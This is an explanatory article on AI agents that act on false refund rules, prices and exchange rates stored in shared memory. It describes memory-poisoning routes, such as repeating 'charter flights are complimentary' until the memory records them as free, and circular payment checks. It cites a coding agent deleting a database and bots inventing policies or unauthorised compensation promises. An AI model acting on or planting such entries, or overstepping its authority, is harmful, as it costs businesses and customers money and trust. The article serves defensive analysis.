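# AI agents that act on false prices and policies held in shared memory: financial losses, disputes and controls

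## How AI agents store facts and act on them

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out steps through software tools. Businesses use agents to answer customers, issue refunds, order stock and process invoices. Much of this work depends on facts from outside the conversation, such as an item's price, the deadline for returning it or a supplier's bank account. The agent can look these facts up in the company's records each time, or work from a note that it or another agent saved earlier. If the note is false, the agent may carry out every later step correctly and still pay out money the business did not owe.

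### Tools, context and memory

The language model at the centre of an agent takes in text and produces text. A tool is ordinary software, such as a search of the order database or a payment function, that the surrounding program runs at the model's request. The request, called a tool call, names the tool and gives details such as an order number and an amount. OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), a threat guide from a non-profit software security foundation, lists planning, memory and tool use as the typical elements of an agent.

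At each step, the model can use only what it learned in training and the text it receives as input, which is called its context window. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines context as the set of tokens (words or pieces of words) supplied when the model generates its output. The window has a fixed size, and Anthropic notes that models recall details less accurately as it fills. A support agent with ten thousand past conversations therefore cannot simply reread them all.

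The usual workaround is agent memory, which is information kept outside the model and put back into its input in later steps or sessions. Short-term memory covers the current session, while long-term memory carries over to later ones. AWS's *Add memory to your Amazon Bedrock AgentCore agent* describes a commercial service that automatically extracts user preferences, "important facts" and session summaries from conversations and stores them. AWS suggests it for uses such as invoice approval, and for teams of supply-chain agents that keep their inventory figures consistent through a common store. Such a store is shared memory, meaning agent memory that several agents, or one agent serving several users, can read and sometimes write. Sharing saves each agent from learning the same thing again, but it also spreads one agent's wrong price to every agent and user relying on the store.

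A store soon holds far more than the window can take, so software has to pick a few entries for each task, and it commonly picks by similarity. An embedding model converts each entry into a vector (a long list of numbers) in such a way that texts about similar things get vectors pointing in similar directions. The software converts the current question too, and scores each entry by the cosine of the angle between the two:

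cos(q, m) = (q · m) / (‖q‖ ‖m‖)

Here q is the question's vector and m is the entry's vector. The system adds the highest-scoring entries to the context window. The score measures how similar an entry is to the question in wording and subject, but doesn't account for whether the entry is true, who wrote it, or when.

A system of record is the database or document that a business treats as authoritative for a fact, such as its price list or approved refund policy. According to IBM's *System of record vs. source of truth*, other systems draw their data from it, people go back to it when versions disagree, and it holds a validated version of each piece of information. An entry in agent memory is at best a copy of that version, usually shortened to a sentence. Many memory stores can hold two contradictory entries with no rule for which one takes precedence.

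### One refund rule in five steps

Suppose a courier strike delays a shop's deliveries in March. The operations manager tells the support agent that, until 31 March, it may refund strike-delayed orders of up to €200 without asking for the goods back. The table shows how that instruction leads to a refund on 20 April for a customer whose €180 blender arrived on time. None of the losses is inevitable, but each can happen without any visible error.

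| Step | What the system now holds | What it can lose here |
|---|---|---|
| Written | "Refund strike-delayed orders up to €200 without a return, until 31 March" | Source: who gave the rule, and in what role |
| Condensed or merged | "Refunds up to €200 do not need a return" | Scope and expiry |
| Retrieved | The same sentence, now in the context window | Date, and any newer entry that scored lower |
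| Used as a premise | "This order cost €180, so no return is needed" | The distinction between a remembered rule and the official policy |
| Turned into a tool call | Refund €180, no return | The rule itself |

AI agents can save information to long-term memory without being told to save that particular item. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes four ways information gets there. A agent may be explicitly told to remember something, or it may follow a standing policy to save whatever seems relevant. The system may also summarise a session when the context window fills up or the session ends, or the agent may turn a finished task into a reusable procedure. In the last three cases, the model's own judgement affects what is saved. Dash and colleagues also found that once the decision to save something has been made, agent systems typically store it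 without a check.

Provenance is the record of where a stored fact came from, who wrote it and when. Details left out when the fact is stored are hard to recover later. According to *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of the subject, each entry should carry its source type, timestamp, author, supporting evidence, update history and how its text was transformed. Without these, a later check is limited to the entry's text.

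Condensing does the most damage in the blender example, and probably in general. Another survey, *Always-On Agents* (2026), calls provenance "usually the first casualty of consolidation", because a summary combines many sourced episodes into one unsourced statement. In a deployment described in *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (2026), the merging code rebuilt each entry's metadata from a fixed list of fields and silently dropped all others, including the count of observations that supported the entry. Condensing can damage the content too. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026), GPT-5.4 could solve 19 puzzles every time without memory, but its accuracy on them collapsed as it kept rewriting its notes, even though it had the correct solutions at every rewrite. Puzzles are very different from refund policies, but the result shows that bad source material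 is not the only cause of faulty memories.

*When Memory Becomes Authority* (Zhan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) provides the best measurement of how memory systems handle the source of a claim. The study combined seven memory-writing methods with seven language models and gave each combination 350 claims from sources that did not permit the intended use, such as a third party's report or the assistant's own suggestion. In 48 of the 49 combinations, at least some claims were stored as memories that implied more authority than the source had. On average, this happened to 17.8% of claims, while 74.0% were not stored at all and only 8.2% were stored with the limits of the source intact. With a minimal writing method, the rate of overstated authority was 21.6%, and it rose to 55.8% when the method was required to keep the claim.

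Retrieval can also return outdated facts, because an old price and a new price for the same item match a question about that item almost equally well. Murshed (2026), in *StaleBench*, tested this on 468 facts that had changed over time, such as which team a cyclist rides for, and found that plain similarity search ranked an outdated version first for 53.0% of queries. Sorting the two best matches by date raised the share of correct first results from 46.4% to 92.5%. But this fix needs reliable timestamps, and the old version usually stayed among the top five results, where the model answering the question could still use it. The facts were teams, posts and employers, not prices, but the mechanism is not specific to them. *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (2026), which proposes a competing memory design, reports that ordinary retrieval returned superseded values 15–40% of the time in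 its own tests.

Once the sentence is in the context window, it is just more text alongside the customer's message, the tool results and the system's instructions. Dash and colleagues point out that a model cannot reliably identify the source of a given passage in that mixture. *Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation* (2026) traces the same difficulty to memory stores that keep everything as plain text, which obscures where a statement came from and what standing it has.

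An agent can check a stored fact if the memory links to its original record. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (Nakayashiki, 2026) tested whether agents do so. Six models each inherited six memories and could open the source records of two before making a business decision. One memory stated a ban on repeating a certain discount, and in the condition of interest a newer record had lifted the ban. The models opened that memory's record in about one episode in five, and in 77.3% of episodes they decided as though the ban still held. When the experimenter used one of the two checks to show them the record lifting the ban, 145 of 150 decisions followed it. This suggests that the models could use the correction when they saw it, but usually checked other memories instead.

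A single author at a company constructed this scenario, and it gives no estimate of how often stored rules go stale in real deployments. The tight limit on checks also matters, because models given four checks for six memories chose the critical record 88.7% of the time. The error was to withhold a discount, so the business would have lost an opportunity rather than cash.

In the last step, the payment software receives only an order number, an amount and valid credentials. A refund based on a false memory entry looks like any other unless a log links the payment request to that entry.

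### A valid inference from a false premise

Written out, the agent's reasoning about the blender is short:

1. Refunds up to €200 do not need a return.
2. This refund is for €180.
3. So this refund does not need a return.

The inference is logically valid, since the conclusion must be true if both premises are, but it is unsound because the first premise is false. Someone auditing the steps will find no mistake in them, and a more capable model that accepted the same premise would decide on the same refund.

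The agent did not check whether the refund rule is true today or whether its source had the authority to set one. These are separate checks. A customer might accurately report that the shop once let her neighbour keep a faulty kettle, but her report does not set the shop's policy.

Zhan and colleagues tested whether agents check that a claim's source can authorise an action before they take it. They built 350 pairs of cases from airline, retail and telecom service histories. The two cases in each pair had the same claim and later task but different sources, only one of which authorised the action. When the source was stripped from the memory, seven models took the action in 50.3% of the unauthorised cases and 49.4% of the authorised ones, so authority made practically no difference. GPT-5.5 acted in 54.3% of the unauthorised cases, close to the 56.3% for the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, which suggests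 that a larger model alone does not fix the problem. Stating the source in the memory's text reduced the unauthorised rate only to 40.5%, while a separate authority label reduced it to 5.8%.

The researchers obtained those figures by giving memories to the models directly. When they ran one full pipeline from conversation to tool call, the unauthorised rate was 16.9%, largely because the pipeline did not store most of the claims. Among the claims it did store, the rate was 42.4%.

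The benchmark treats the user's word as authoritative, but a shop can't always do the same. It can rely on a customer for her home address, but not for the refund policy when she wants a refund. Before software can enforce these distinctions, the business has to specify who has authority over each fact for each use, such as the pricing team over prices.

### Where false stored facts come from

A false stored fact is an untrue entry in an agent's memory. The model may have generated it without a source. For example, when asked about returns with no policy in its context, the model answers "60 days", and the session summary records that as the shop's rule. Someone may also have planted the entry through an email, web page or document that the agent read. Or the entry may be out of date because a price rose or a supplier changed banks and the memory was not updated.

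Real entries do not always have a single origin. In the blender example, the strike arrangement had expired, but the general rule that the agent applied had never been policy; the merging step created it. The wording of a stored rule doesn't show whether it is out of date, was created by merging, or was written by a fraudster.

Memory poisoning means deliberately getting false or harmful content stored in an agent's memory. OWASP's scenarios include a corrupted refund policy in shared memory and an AI travel agent whose memory lists chartered flights as free. In ordinary prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads. Dash and colleagues observe that this text has to be present every time the attacker wants an effect, whereas memory poisoning needs only one successful write.

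A cascading hallucination is a model's false statement that is stored or passed on and then reinforced by later steps or other agents. OWASP's guide is not quite consistent about whether this requires an attacker. In its general account, a cascade can start without one, when an agent misreads a suspicious transaction as legitimate and later agents validate that reading and act on it. But its list of threats calls the problem "Cascading Hallucination Attacks", and each scenario there begins with an attacker, such as one who feeds false exchange rates to agents that negotiate currency deals.

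Poisoning refers to how a falsehood entered memory and cascading to how it spread, so both terms can apply to the same falsehood. This happens when someone plants a false product detail and a sales agent repeats it, saves its own answer and passes it to other agents. A price that has merely expired is neither poisoned nor hallucinated, so a business that treats false stored facts purely as a security problem will miss it.

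A one-off wrong answer can mislead the customer who receives it, but the agent does not carry it into the next conversation. A stored error comes back whenever a similar question retrieves it, and if the memory is shared, it also reaches other agents and customers.

OWASP lists the poisoning of training data as a separate risk. Training builds the falsehood into the model's parameters, where it can affect every business that uses the model and can't be found and deleted as a single entry. A false memory entry affects only the agents that read the store containing it, starting with the next retrieval. An administrator who finds the entry can delete it in seconds, but other agents may already have merged it into their own entries.

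## A false refund rule and a false flight price: the OWASP scenarios

OWASP's threat guide contains three short scenarios in which agents lose money by acting on false information. Customer-service agents read incorrect refund policies from a shared memory, an AI travel agent learns that charter flights are free, and agents that negotiate currency deals use false exchange rates. Each scenario is one sentence long and includes no company name, date or amount. The scenarios describe possible failures, not reported incidents, so that developers can look for the same weakness in their own systems.

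The guide gives specific details when it describes real incidents elsewhere. Its entry on Amazon's Q coding assistant gives the version number of the compromised update, and its entry on Replit's coding agent describes how the agent deleted a real database. The three scenarios involving money have no such details. They show that security specialists consider these failures plausible, but not how often they happen.

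OWASP first published the guide on 17 February 2025, and the scenarios appear in version 1.1, dated December 2025. That same month, OWASP (2025) announced a separate list of the ten most serious risks for agentic applications, with a review board that included specialists from NIST (the US standards institute) and the Alan Turing Institute. FINOS's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, a summary page in an AI governance framework, shows that memory poisoning is on that list. Its inclusion reflects expert judgement about danger rather than a count of cases.

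### Incorrect refund policies in shared memory

In the refund scenario, an attacker corrupts the shared memory that a group of customer-service agents consult when they decide cases. OWASP gives the results as "incorrect policy reinforcement, financial loss, and customer disputes". It doesn't specify how the attacker gets the false policy in, but the guide's general account of memory poisoning includes a possible route. When users share a memory, what one user puts there can affect the rest. A customer might write in a chat that "your colleague confirmed last week that opened items get a full refund within 90 days". If software summarises the chat for the shared memory and keeps only the part about opened items, the memory will contain a new refund rule with no sign that a customer supplied it.

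To see what this could cost, take a retailer with invented figures. Its approved policy allows refunds only on unopened items within 30 days, and its agents handle 4,000 refund requests a day. The false rule about opened items makes the agents pay 200 requests a day that they should refuse, at an average of $60 each. The daily loss is $12,000. If the retailer finds the rule after six days, the total is:

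loss = requests per day × share wrongly paid × average refund × days

loss = 4,000 × 0.05 × $60 × 6 = $72,000

The false rule changes the outcome of only one request in twenty, because most customers either already qualify under the approved policy or fall outside both rules. A reviewer who samples a few dozen decisions may therefore see only one or two bad ones, each with a plausible explanation.

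Sharing the memory makes the loss larger. Suppose ten agents split the requests evenly and each keeps its own notes. A false rule in one agent's notes causes 20 wrong refunds a day and a loss of $7,200 over six days. If the agents share one store, the same false rule reaches all ten and the loss is ten times as large, with no extra work by the attacker.

The formula assumes a fixed share of wrong refunds, which probably understates the retailer's loss. Generous refund terms attract claims, especially once somebody posts them on a bargain-hunting forum. If wrong refunds double from the fourth day, the six-day total rises from $72,000 to $108,000. However, these totals are the amounts paid out, and the net loss is smaller if the goods come back in a condition to resell. At a resale value of $25 per item, the $72,000 payout would become a net loss of $42,000, before the cost of handling the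 returns.

Most of this money goes to people who did nothing wrong. An attacker who claims ten of the 200 refunds takes $600 a day, while the retailer loses $12,000. OWASP doesn't say what the attacker wants. The attack could be a small fraud that causes much larger losses as a side effect, or an attempt to hurt the business. The retailer would lose the same $12,000 a day without any attacker if a model hallucinated the 90-day rule or a manager forgot to cancel a holiday promotion.

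The problem could plausibly go unnoticed for six days, at least if the retailer looks only at totals. Suppose it normally approves 1,200 refunds a day, with a day-to-day standard deviation (a measure of typical spread) of 100. The false rule raises the count to about 1,400, or two standard deviations above normal. If daily counts follow a bell curve, ordinary variation alone produces a day that high about once in six weeks, so a manager could reasonably ignore the first one. The standard deviation of a six-day average is smaller, at 100/√6, or about 41, and the same increase of 200 is nearly five times that. A weekly report would therefore show the problem clearly even if the daily one did not. This assumes that the days vary independently, which would not hold if there were a faulty batch of products or in the week after Christmas.

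One way the "policy reinforcement" in the scenario could happen is that agents save their decisions. After a wrong refund, the session summary might read "Approved refund on opened headphones, day 74", and the next agent to search for a similar case would find both the false rule and a precedent that agrees with it. If the system saves one such note per refund, the shared memory holds 1,200 of them after six days. Deleting the original rule doesn't remove these notes, and a model that reads five past approvals of opened items may well approve a sixth even without the rule.

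A false refund policy can also make agents refund too little. In OWASP's scenario, the policies are described only as incorrect. The mention of financial loss suggests overpayment, but a false entry could just as easily lead agents to refuse refunds on opened items that the approved policy covers. If agents wrongly refused 200 refunds a day at $60 each, the retailer would keep $12,000 a day that it owed to customers. Its accounts would look better than usual, so the first sign of trouble would be customer complaints, which some of those affected would never make.

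### After the retailer finds the false rule

Correcting the memory stops new losses but doesn't reverse the wrong refunds already approved, which the retailer first has to find. Over the six days, its agents approved about 8,400 refunds, of which 1,200 were wrong. If the logs record which memory entry each decision used, staff can find the 1,200 in minutes. Otherwise they have to recheck all 8,400, which at five minutes each takes 700 hours, or months of work for one employee. OWASP treats missing or incomplete logs as a separate threat, which it calls repudiation and untraceability.

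The refunds are hard to reverse. The retailer can ask 1,200 customers to return money it had told them was theirs, or it can try to charge their cards again, which they may contest. If a quarter of them pay when asked, the retailer recovers $18,000 and is still $54,000 short. The request also annoys the customers, most of whom acted in good faith. At $60 per customer, many retailers would probably write the money off.

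Writing off the loss leaves customers treated unequally. Someone who returned opened headphones on the sixth day got $60, but someone who tried the next morning got nothing. During the six days, a customer using the chat could get a refund that a human clerk following the approved policy would have denied over the phone. Two chat customers with identical cases could also get different answers, since similarity search might retrieve the false rule for a message about "opened items" and miss it for one about "a kettle I tried once". The retailer could offer the same terms to people it had correctly refused, but if 200 people a day had made such requests in the six days before the false rule appeared, paying them too would cost another $72,000.

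The hardest disputes will probably be with customers whom an agent has promised a refund that the retailer has not yet paid. Suppose approved refunds take two days to go out. When the retailer finds the false rule at the end of the sixth day, it has paid $48,000 and has yet to send another $24,000 to 400 customers. It can cancel those payments, but each of the 400 has a written confirmation, and some will have acted on it, for example by buying a replacement elsewhere or throwing away the packaging. Whether the retailer has to honour the promise is a legal question. A Canadian tribunal has already ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after the airline's chatbot misdescribed a refund rule.

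A retailer that keeps its promises avoids these disputes and pays the full $72,000. That may well be sensible for $60 refunds, but honoring a false price on something expensive would be much harder to accept.

### A charter flight priced at zero

In the travel scenario, an attacker repeats a false pricing rule to an AI travel agent until the agent's memory records chartered flights as free. OWASP says this allows unauthorised bookings and bypasses payment validation. OWASP does not explain how the repetition works or how the bypass happens.

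Repeating a false price can make the correct one less likely to be retrieved. Suppose the store holds one correct entry, "Charter flights: charge the operator's quoted price", and the attacker's chats have added eight versions of "Charter flights are complimentary". The software puts the five best matches in the context window. If all nine entries match a question about charter prices about equally well, it picks five almost at random, and the correct entry has a 5/9 chance, or about 56%, of being included. With 49 false versions, the chance falls to 10%. Even when the correct entry is included, the context window also contains four false ones that contradict it.

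Some memory systems merge duplicates, which stops them from crowding out other entries but may help the attacker in another way. The software might count each repetition as further support for the false entry, or give the merged entry the date of the latest chat. Sorting by date helps when the problem is an old price, but here the false entry is the newest. Counting repetitions is also unreliable, because eight statements from one person still come from a single source. The software would have to count independent sources, and even that fails if the attacker opens eight accounts.

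In a related example from the OWASP guide, an attacker manipulates an automated expenses system without storing a false rule. The attacker keeps submitting slightly altered fraudulent claims, which the agent flags at first but later approves because the repetition has shifted what it treats as normal. This would be harder to clean up than the entry about free flights. An administrator can find that entry by searching the memory store for "charter", but the expenses agent may have only a long list of past claims, none of which states a rule.

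In the flight example, whose figures are also invented, the correct price of a charter flight is $18,000, but the travel agent's memory lists it as $0. When a customer asks to book, the agent retrieves that price and sends a $0 booking to the payment check. The check compares the proposed charge with the expected price, which it reads from the same memory. Both are $0, so the booking passes, and the aircraft operator later bills the travel company.

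The company's loss depends on what it pays the operator. If the $18,000 includes a $3,000 margin, the company loses $15,000 in cash and the $3,000 profit it would have made on a paying customer. If staff notice the booking before departure, they can cancel it, perhaps for a fee. After the flight, the company can only pursue the passenger, who may have given a false name or may be an innocent buyer who traded miles, vouchers or favours for the seat.

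The bypass could also happen without any check running, because booking software often skips the payment step when the total is zero. A company can easily fix this by rejecting any charter flight priced at $0, but the attacker can then teach the agent that charter flights cost $180. A check that relies on the same memory would accept that price too.

In the guide's section on tool misuse, an attacker manipulates a booking system's function call so that it reserves 500 seats instead of one. That could be an expensive mistake, but correcting the request ends it. A false price in memory, by contrast, applies to every later booking that retrieves it. If three charter flights were booked at $0, the company would collect $54,000 less than it should, and the second and third customers need not have any connection with the attacker.

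### Why a check against the same memory always passes

Call the correct price *p*, the price in memory *m* and the proposed charge *c*. The agent sets the charge by copying the memory:

c = m

The payment check then compares c with m, and they match whatever *p* is. An $18,000 flight passes at $0, $180 or $18,000, so passing the check doesn't show whether the price is right.

Probability makes the same point. Suppose one stored price in a thousand is false. After a check, the chance that a price is false given that it passed is:

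P(false | pass) = P(pass | false) × P(false) / P(pass)

The circular check passes every price, false or correct, so P(pass | false) and P(pass) both equal 1, and the chance that a price which passes is false remains one in a thousand. The check uses computing time and adds a reassuring line to the log, but it provides no evidence about the price. Suppose instead that the check looks the price up in the operator's current quotation, catches 95% of false prices and never rejects a correct one. The chance that a price which passes is false then drops to about one in 20,000.

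Comparing the charge with the price in memory can catch copying errors. If the agent reads $18,000 from memory and then sends a charge of $1,800, the check stops the payment. But people who see "price validated" in a log may think the check also confirmed that the price in memory was correct.

Circular checks can be harder to spot in real systems than in this example, because what looks like a second source may get its price from the first. A company might add a second agent to review the first agent's bookings, but if both retrieve prices from the shared memory, the reviewer will approve the $0 flight for the same reason that the first agent proposed it. Checking prices against past sales fails once a few flights have sold at $0, because the sales history then contains the false price. The official price list is also unreliable as a check if an agent can update it from its own notes.

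A payment check is therefore independent if it reads the price at the time of payment from a system of record that the travel agent can't write to, such as the operator's quotation or a price list that only the pricing team can edit. OWASP also advises validating new memory entries against other agents or trusted sources before storing them. Those agents and sources need to be independent in the same way, since agents that have all read the false price will agree on it.

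An independent source can be wrong. Somebody on the pricing team might type $1,800 instead of $18,000, and the wrong price would pass the check. But an attacker could not defeat the check by repeatedly telling a chatbot that flights are free, because the chats never reach the price list.

### A false exchange rate in a negotiation

In the currency scenario, an attacker injects false information about exchange rates, and agents then negotiate deals at unrealistic values. OWASP lists capital loss and market instability as the results. The guide puts the scenario under cascading hallucination, which it classes as a memory-based threat, but it doesn't specify where the agents get the false rate. The rate might come from a stored entry, a message from another agent or a faulty data feed.

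Suppose a company's purchasing agent needs 1,000,000 euros and takes the exchange rate from memory. The market rate is $1.10 per euro, but the rate in memory is $1.30, and the agent agrees to buy at that rate. The company pays $1,300,000 for euros that cost $1,100,000 on the market, overpaying by $200,000 in a single deal. These figures are invented too.

The size of the loss depends on what the seller charges. A false rate changes what the agent considers a reasonable price, but a seller may ask for less. A bank that knows nothing about the error might offer euros at $1.11, and the agent would accept what looks like a bargain. The company would then overpay by only $10,000 against the market rate. If a seller starts at $1.29 and the two settle at $1.20, the overpayment is $100,000. The company loses the whole $200,000 only if the seller asks for about $1.30, and the most likely such seller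 is the person who planted the rate or somebody working with them.

The direction of the error also matters. If the memory gives the rate as $1.00 when euros actually trade at $1.10, an agent buying euros refuses every reasonable offer as too expensive. The company loses no money on the exchange, although it may miss a payment to a supplier that wants euros. An agent selling euros would accept $1.00 for each one and lose $100,000 on a million euros. An attacker therefore needs to know whether the agent is buying or selling, which is more than the refund attacker had to know.

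A company might forbid its agent to pay more than the expected rate, but this check is also circular if the expected rate comes from memory. A deal at $1.29 would pass because it is below the stored rate of $1.30, and the log may even record a saving of $10,000. A limit of 1% above the live market rate of $1.10 would block any deal above $1.111.

Storing an exchange rate is also hard to justify. A refund policy may stay the same for a year, so keeping a note of it saves the agent a lookup and usually does no harm. But an exchange rate changes throughout the trading day, so yesterday's rate is already slightly wrong. An agent about to spend a million dollars should request a fresh quote, and the company has little reason to let it remember an old one.

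Market instability seems the weakest part of the scenario. A million euros is tiny in the currency markets, and other traders would quickly take advantage of anyone paying $1.30. For false rates to move a market, many agents would have to rely on the same source and trade in the same direction before anyone noticed. The guide gives no amounts or number of agents that would make this likely. A single company could lose money even if only its own agent used the false rate.

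### Many small losses or one large loss

Losses build up at very different speeds in the invented examples. The table assumes that refund requests arrive evenly over 24 hours, and that the travel company and the currency buyer each make one deal in the first hour.

| False entry | Lost after one hour | Lost after one day | Lost after six days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund rule, $60 per wrong refund | $500 | $12,000 | $72,000 |
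| Flight price, one booking | $18,000 | $18,000 | $18,000 |
| Exchange rate, one purchase | $200,000 | $200,000 | $200,000 |

The false refund rule takes a day and a half to cost as much as one free flight, and almost 17 days to cost as much as the currency deal. Fast detection can therefore contain a false rule, since a retailer that finds it within an hour has lost very little. Finding the false exchange rate that quickly doesn't prevent the loss if the purchase has already gone through, so prices on expensive items need to be checked before payment.

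The size of each payment also affects who sees it. A $60 refund is too small for most businesses to send to a manager, and the false rule can produce thousands of them without any one looking odd. The currency purchase is large enough that a person would probably have to approve it. But a correct purchase of a million euros would also cost $1,100,000, so the reviewer would have to compare the rate with the market to find the error. The customer pays $0 for the free flight, which is below any spending limit, and the $18,000 cost appears only when the operator's bill arrives.

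Disputes follow a similar pattern. The refund rule affects 1,200 of the retailer's customers, with $60 at stake for each, so arguing with them would mostly use up staff time and goodwill. In the currency deal, a single seller has a completed contract at an excellent price and would lose $200,000 by undoing it.

The two cases differ in how often the false entry applies and how much money depends on it each time, and whether the entry is a rule or a price is only a rough guide to this. If a shop's memory lists a $60 kettle at $6 and agents sell 200 a day, the shop loses $54 on each kettle and $10,800 a day, a series of small losses much like those from the refund rule. A false rule that one supplier's invoices need no approval could sit unused for months and then let through a single fraudulent invoice for $200,000.

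## Invented policies told to customers: Air Canada and Cursor

OWASP's refund and pricing scenarios are hypothetical, but real businesses have had to deal with false policies that their own systems gave to customers. The February 2024 Canadian ruling against Air Canada concerned a chatbot's wrong answer about bereavement fares. In April 2025, a support bot for Cursor, an AI coding assistant, told a user about a one-device limit that the company then denied. Nobody has shown that shared agent memory played a part in either case, but both show what can happen once a false policy reaches a customer.

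### A discount claimed after the flight

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day Moffatt visited Air Canada's website to find a flight from Vancouver and asked the chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers who had "already travelled" could apply for the reduced rate "within 90 days of the date your ticket was issued", according to a screenshot quoted in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Rivers, 2024), the decision of British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. The reply linked to the airline's bereavement travel page, which ruled out requests made after the trip.

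Moffatt booked the outbound flight the same day for $794.98 and the return flight five days later for $845.38 (all amounts in this case are in Canadian dollars). An airline employee had estimated the bereavement fare by telephone at about $380 each way, but there is no evidence that the employee and Moffatt discussed claiming it later. Moffatt applied for the reduced fare on 17 November, well within the 90-day limit, and Air Canada refused. In February 2023, after Moffatt sent the screenshot, a representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the issue so that it could update the chatbot. Air Canada still did not refund the difference.

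Moffatt, who had no lawyer, did not name a legal theory. Rivers treated the claim as negligent misrepresentation, which required Moffatt to prove five things on the balance of probabilities:

1. Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care.
2. Its statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading.
3. It made the statement negligently.
4. Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement.
5. That reliance caused a loss.

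Air Canada owed the customer a duty of care as their service provider, and the chatbot's answer contradicted the policy page. On negligence, Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot, but did not explain why. Rivers took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called that "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it.

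The airline also said the correct policy was on its website. Rivers replied that the airline had not explained why customers should trust that page more than the chatbot, or why they should check one part of a website against another. He found that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the chatbot, and accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at short notice at full price.

Air Canada's last argument was that its tariff, the document containing its contract terms, protected it. The airline described the terms but did not submit them as evidence, so this defence failed. It also provided no information about the nature of its chatbot. An airline that submitted its tariff and records of careful chatbot testing would have had a stronger case.

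### How the tribunal calculated the award

Rivers aimed to put Moffatt in the position they would have been in without the false statement, so he calculated the difference between what Moffatt paid and what they would have paid at the bereavement fare. Air Canada gave no evidence of that fare, so he accepted Moffatt's figure of $380 and added the charges and taxes that every passenger pays.

| | Vancouver to Toronto | Toronto to Vancouver |
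|---|---|---|
| Fare paid | $695.00 | $681.00 |
| Fixed charges | $62.12 | $67.12 |
| Tax on the fare paid | $37.86 | $97.26 |
| Total paid | $794.98 | $845.38 |
| Total with a $380 fare and lower tax | $464.23 | $505.25 |
| Difference | $330.75 | $340.13 |

The differences add up to $670.88, but Rivers awarded $650.88 because the decision contains two addition errors of $10 each, both in the airline's favour. It gives the reduced cost of the outbound trip as $474.23 instead of $464.23, and the total paid as $1,630.36 instead of $1,640.36.

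Interest of $36.14 and tribunal fees of $125 brought the order to $812.02. Air Canada wanted credit for a $200 coupon it had offered, but Moffatt said they had not accepted it, and Rivers allowed no deduction.

### How much weight the decision carries

Decisions of a small-claims tribunal do not bind higher courts, and Rivers decided this case on written submissions without an oral hearing. Air Canada sent an employee to represent it and did not submit its most important document. In a post to a mailing list of legal scholars, Steve Hedley called the ruling "a low-level decision" that analysed the problem rather superficially, and he expected many similar cases (Hedley, 2024, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*). Sookman (2024) described the decision as an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools.

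The decision also contains little about language models specifically. *Courts to Companies* (2026), a PYMNTS trade article about chatbot errors, presents the false fare rule as an AI system filling a gap in its knowledge, but Rivers had no evidence of that. An employee might have written the rule into a script, or the airline might have changed its policy and forgotten to update the chatbot.

PYMNTS also claims that courts, regulators and insurers now agree that a company is responsible for what its model said. It cites only one court or tribunal ruling, Moffatt, since its other example, Cursor, did not involve a judgment. Barnes Law's *AI Liability In Business Contracts* (2026) also bases its account of customer claims on Moffatt. This suggests that no prominent decision from 2025 or 2026 has followed, limited or rejected Moffatt, although small claims often attract little notice.

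In a related Chinese case from January 2026, a user named Liang asked an AI system about a university, and it described a campus that did not exist, according to Sixth Tone. When Liang challenged the answer, the system promised compensation if the answer was wrong and suggested suing in the Hangzhou Internet Court. City News Service reports that the system promised 100,000 yuan and that Liang sued for 9,999 yuan. The court rejected the claim because an AI system cannot make a legally binding expression of intent and the developer had not authorised this one to make promises on its behalf. Gowling WLG reports that neither side appealed, so the judgment is final.

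The facts are very different from those in Moffatt, although the rulings look like opposites. Liang sued the developer of a general AI system over incorrect information about an unrelated university, whereas Moffatt sued an airline over its own fares. The Hangzhou court required proof of fault and concrete damage, according to CADE Project's *Chinese court rules AI developer not automatically liable for hallucination errors*. Moffatt had to prove much the same things and could point to two overpriced tickets. Liang would probably have lost in British Columbia too. There is no sign that the Hangzhou court considered Moffatt. Its ruling doesn't settle whether a Chinese airline would be liable if its chatbot misstated the airline's own refund rules.

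### Cursor's one-device rule

Anysphere, the company that makes Cursor, faced public complaints instead of a lawsuit. In April 2025, users found that Cursor logged them out when they switched between computers. One of them emailed customer support and got a reply from "Sam", an AI bot, which eWeek quotes as saying that Cursor worked with "one device per subscription as a core security feature". The explanation was believable because it matched what users were seeing. *A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025) reports that a user's posts on Reddit and Hacker News spread the story quickly among developers.

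NDTV quotes Cursor cofounder Michael Truell as writing on Reddit, "We have no such policy," and telling users they were free to use Cursor on multiple machines. He also said the company had changed how it secured login sessions and was investigating whether the change had caused the logouts.

Posts on Cursor's forum suggest that the bot's rule had some basis. In *Auto logout frequently when use in [Maybe] multiple devices*, a reply that appears to come from the company confirms that customers can use Cursor on only one machine at a time, and blames the logouts on unintended side effects of a recent change. In *macOs with virtualized Fedora*, v-machine asked about the policy, and one answer was that two or three computers were fine but that simultaneous use might look like misuse. A limit on simultaneous use is much weaker than the bot's limit of one device per subscription. The bot may have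 garbled a real restriction, just as merging removed the conditions from the blender refund rule. Truell's correction did not explain where the bot's answer came from.

The financial damage is hard to establish. Goldman reports that users cancelled subscriptions but gives no number, and Anysphere did not respond to her request for comment. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1039* also attributes the cancellations to reports. The one former customer Goldman names left over a different fault that support had failed to fix. Some forum users threatened to leave over the logouts themselves, so even a reliable count of cancellations would not show how many the false policy caused. eWeek reports refunds to affected users, but Truell himself mentioned a refund only for the user who had complained.

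### If the answers had entered a shared memory

Air Canada's false rule came to light because the staff handling refunds used the real policy. Moffatt applied for the refund six days after the chatbot's answer, and the contradiction led to a dispute. If the chatbot had saved the 90-day rule to a memory shared with an AI refund agent, the agent would probably have approved Moffatt's application and every similar one. No customer would have complained, and the airline would have lost about $670 on each comparable round trip until someone examined the refund totals.

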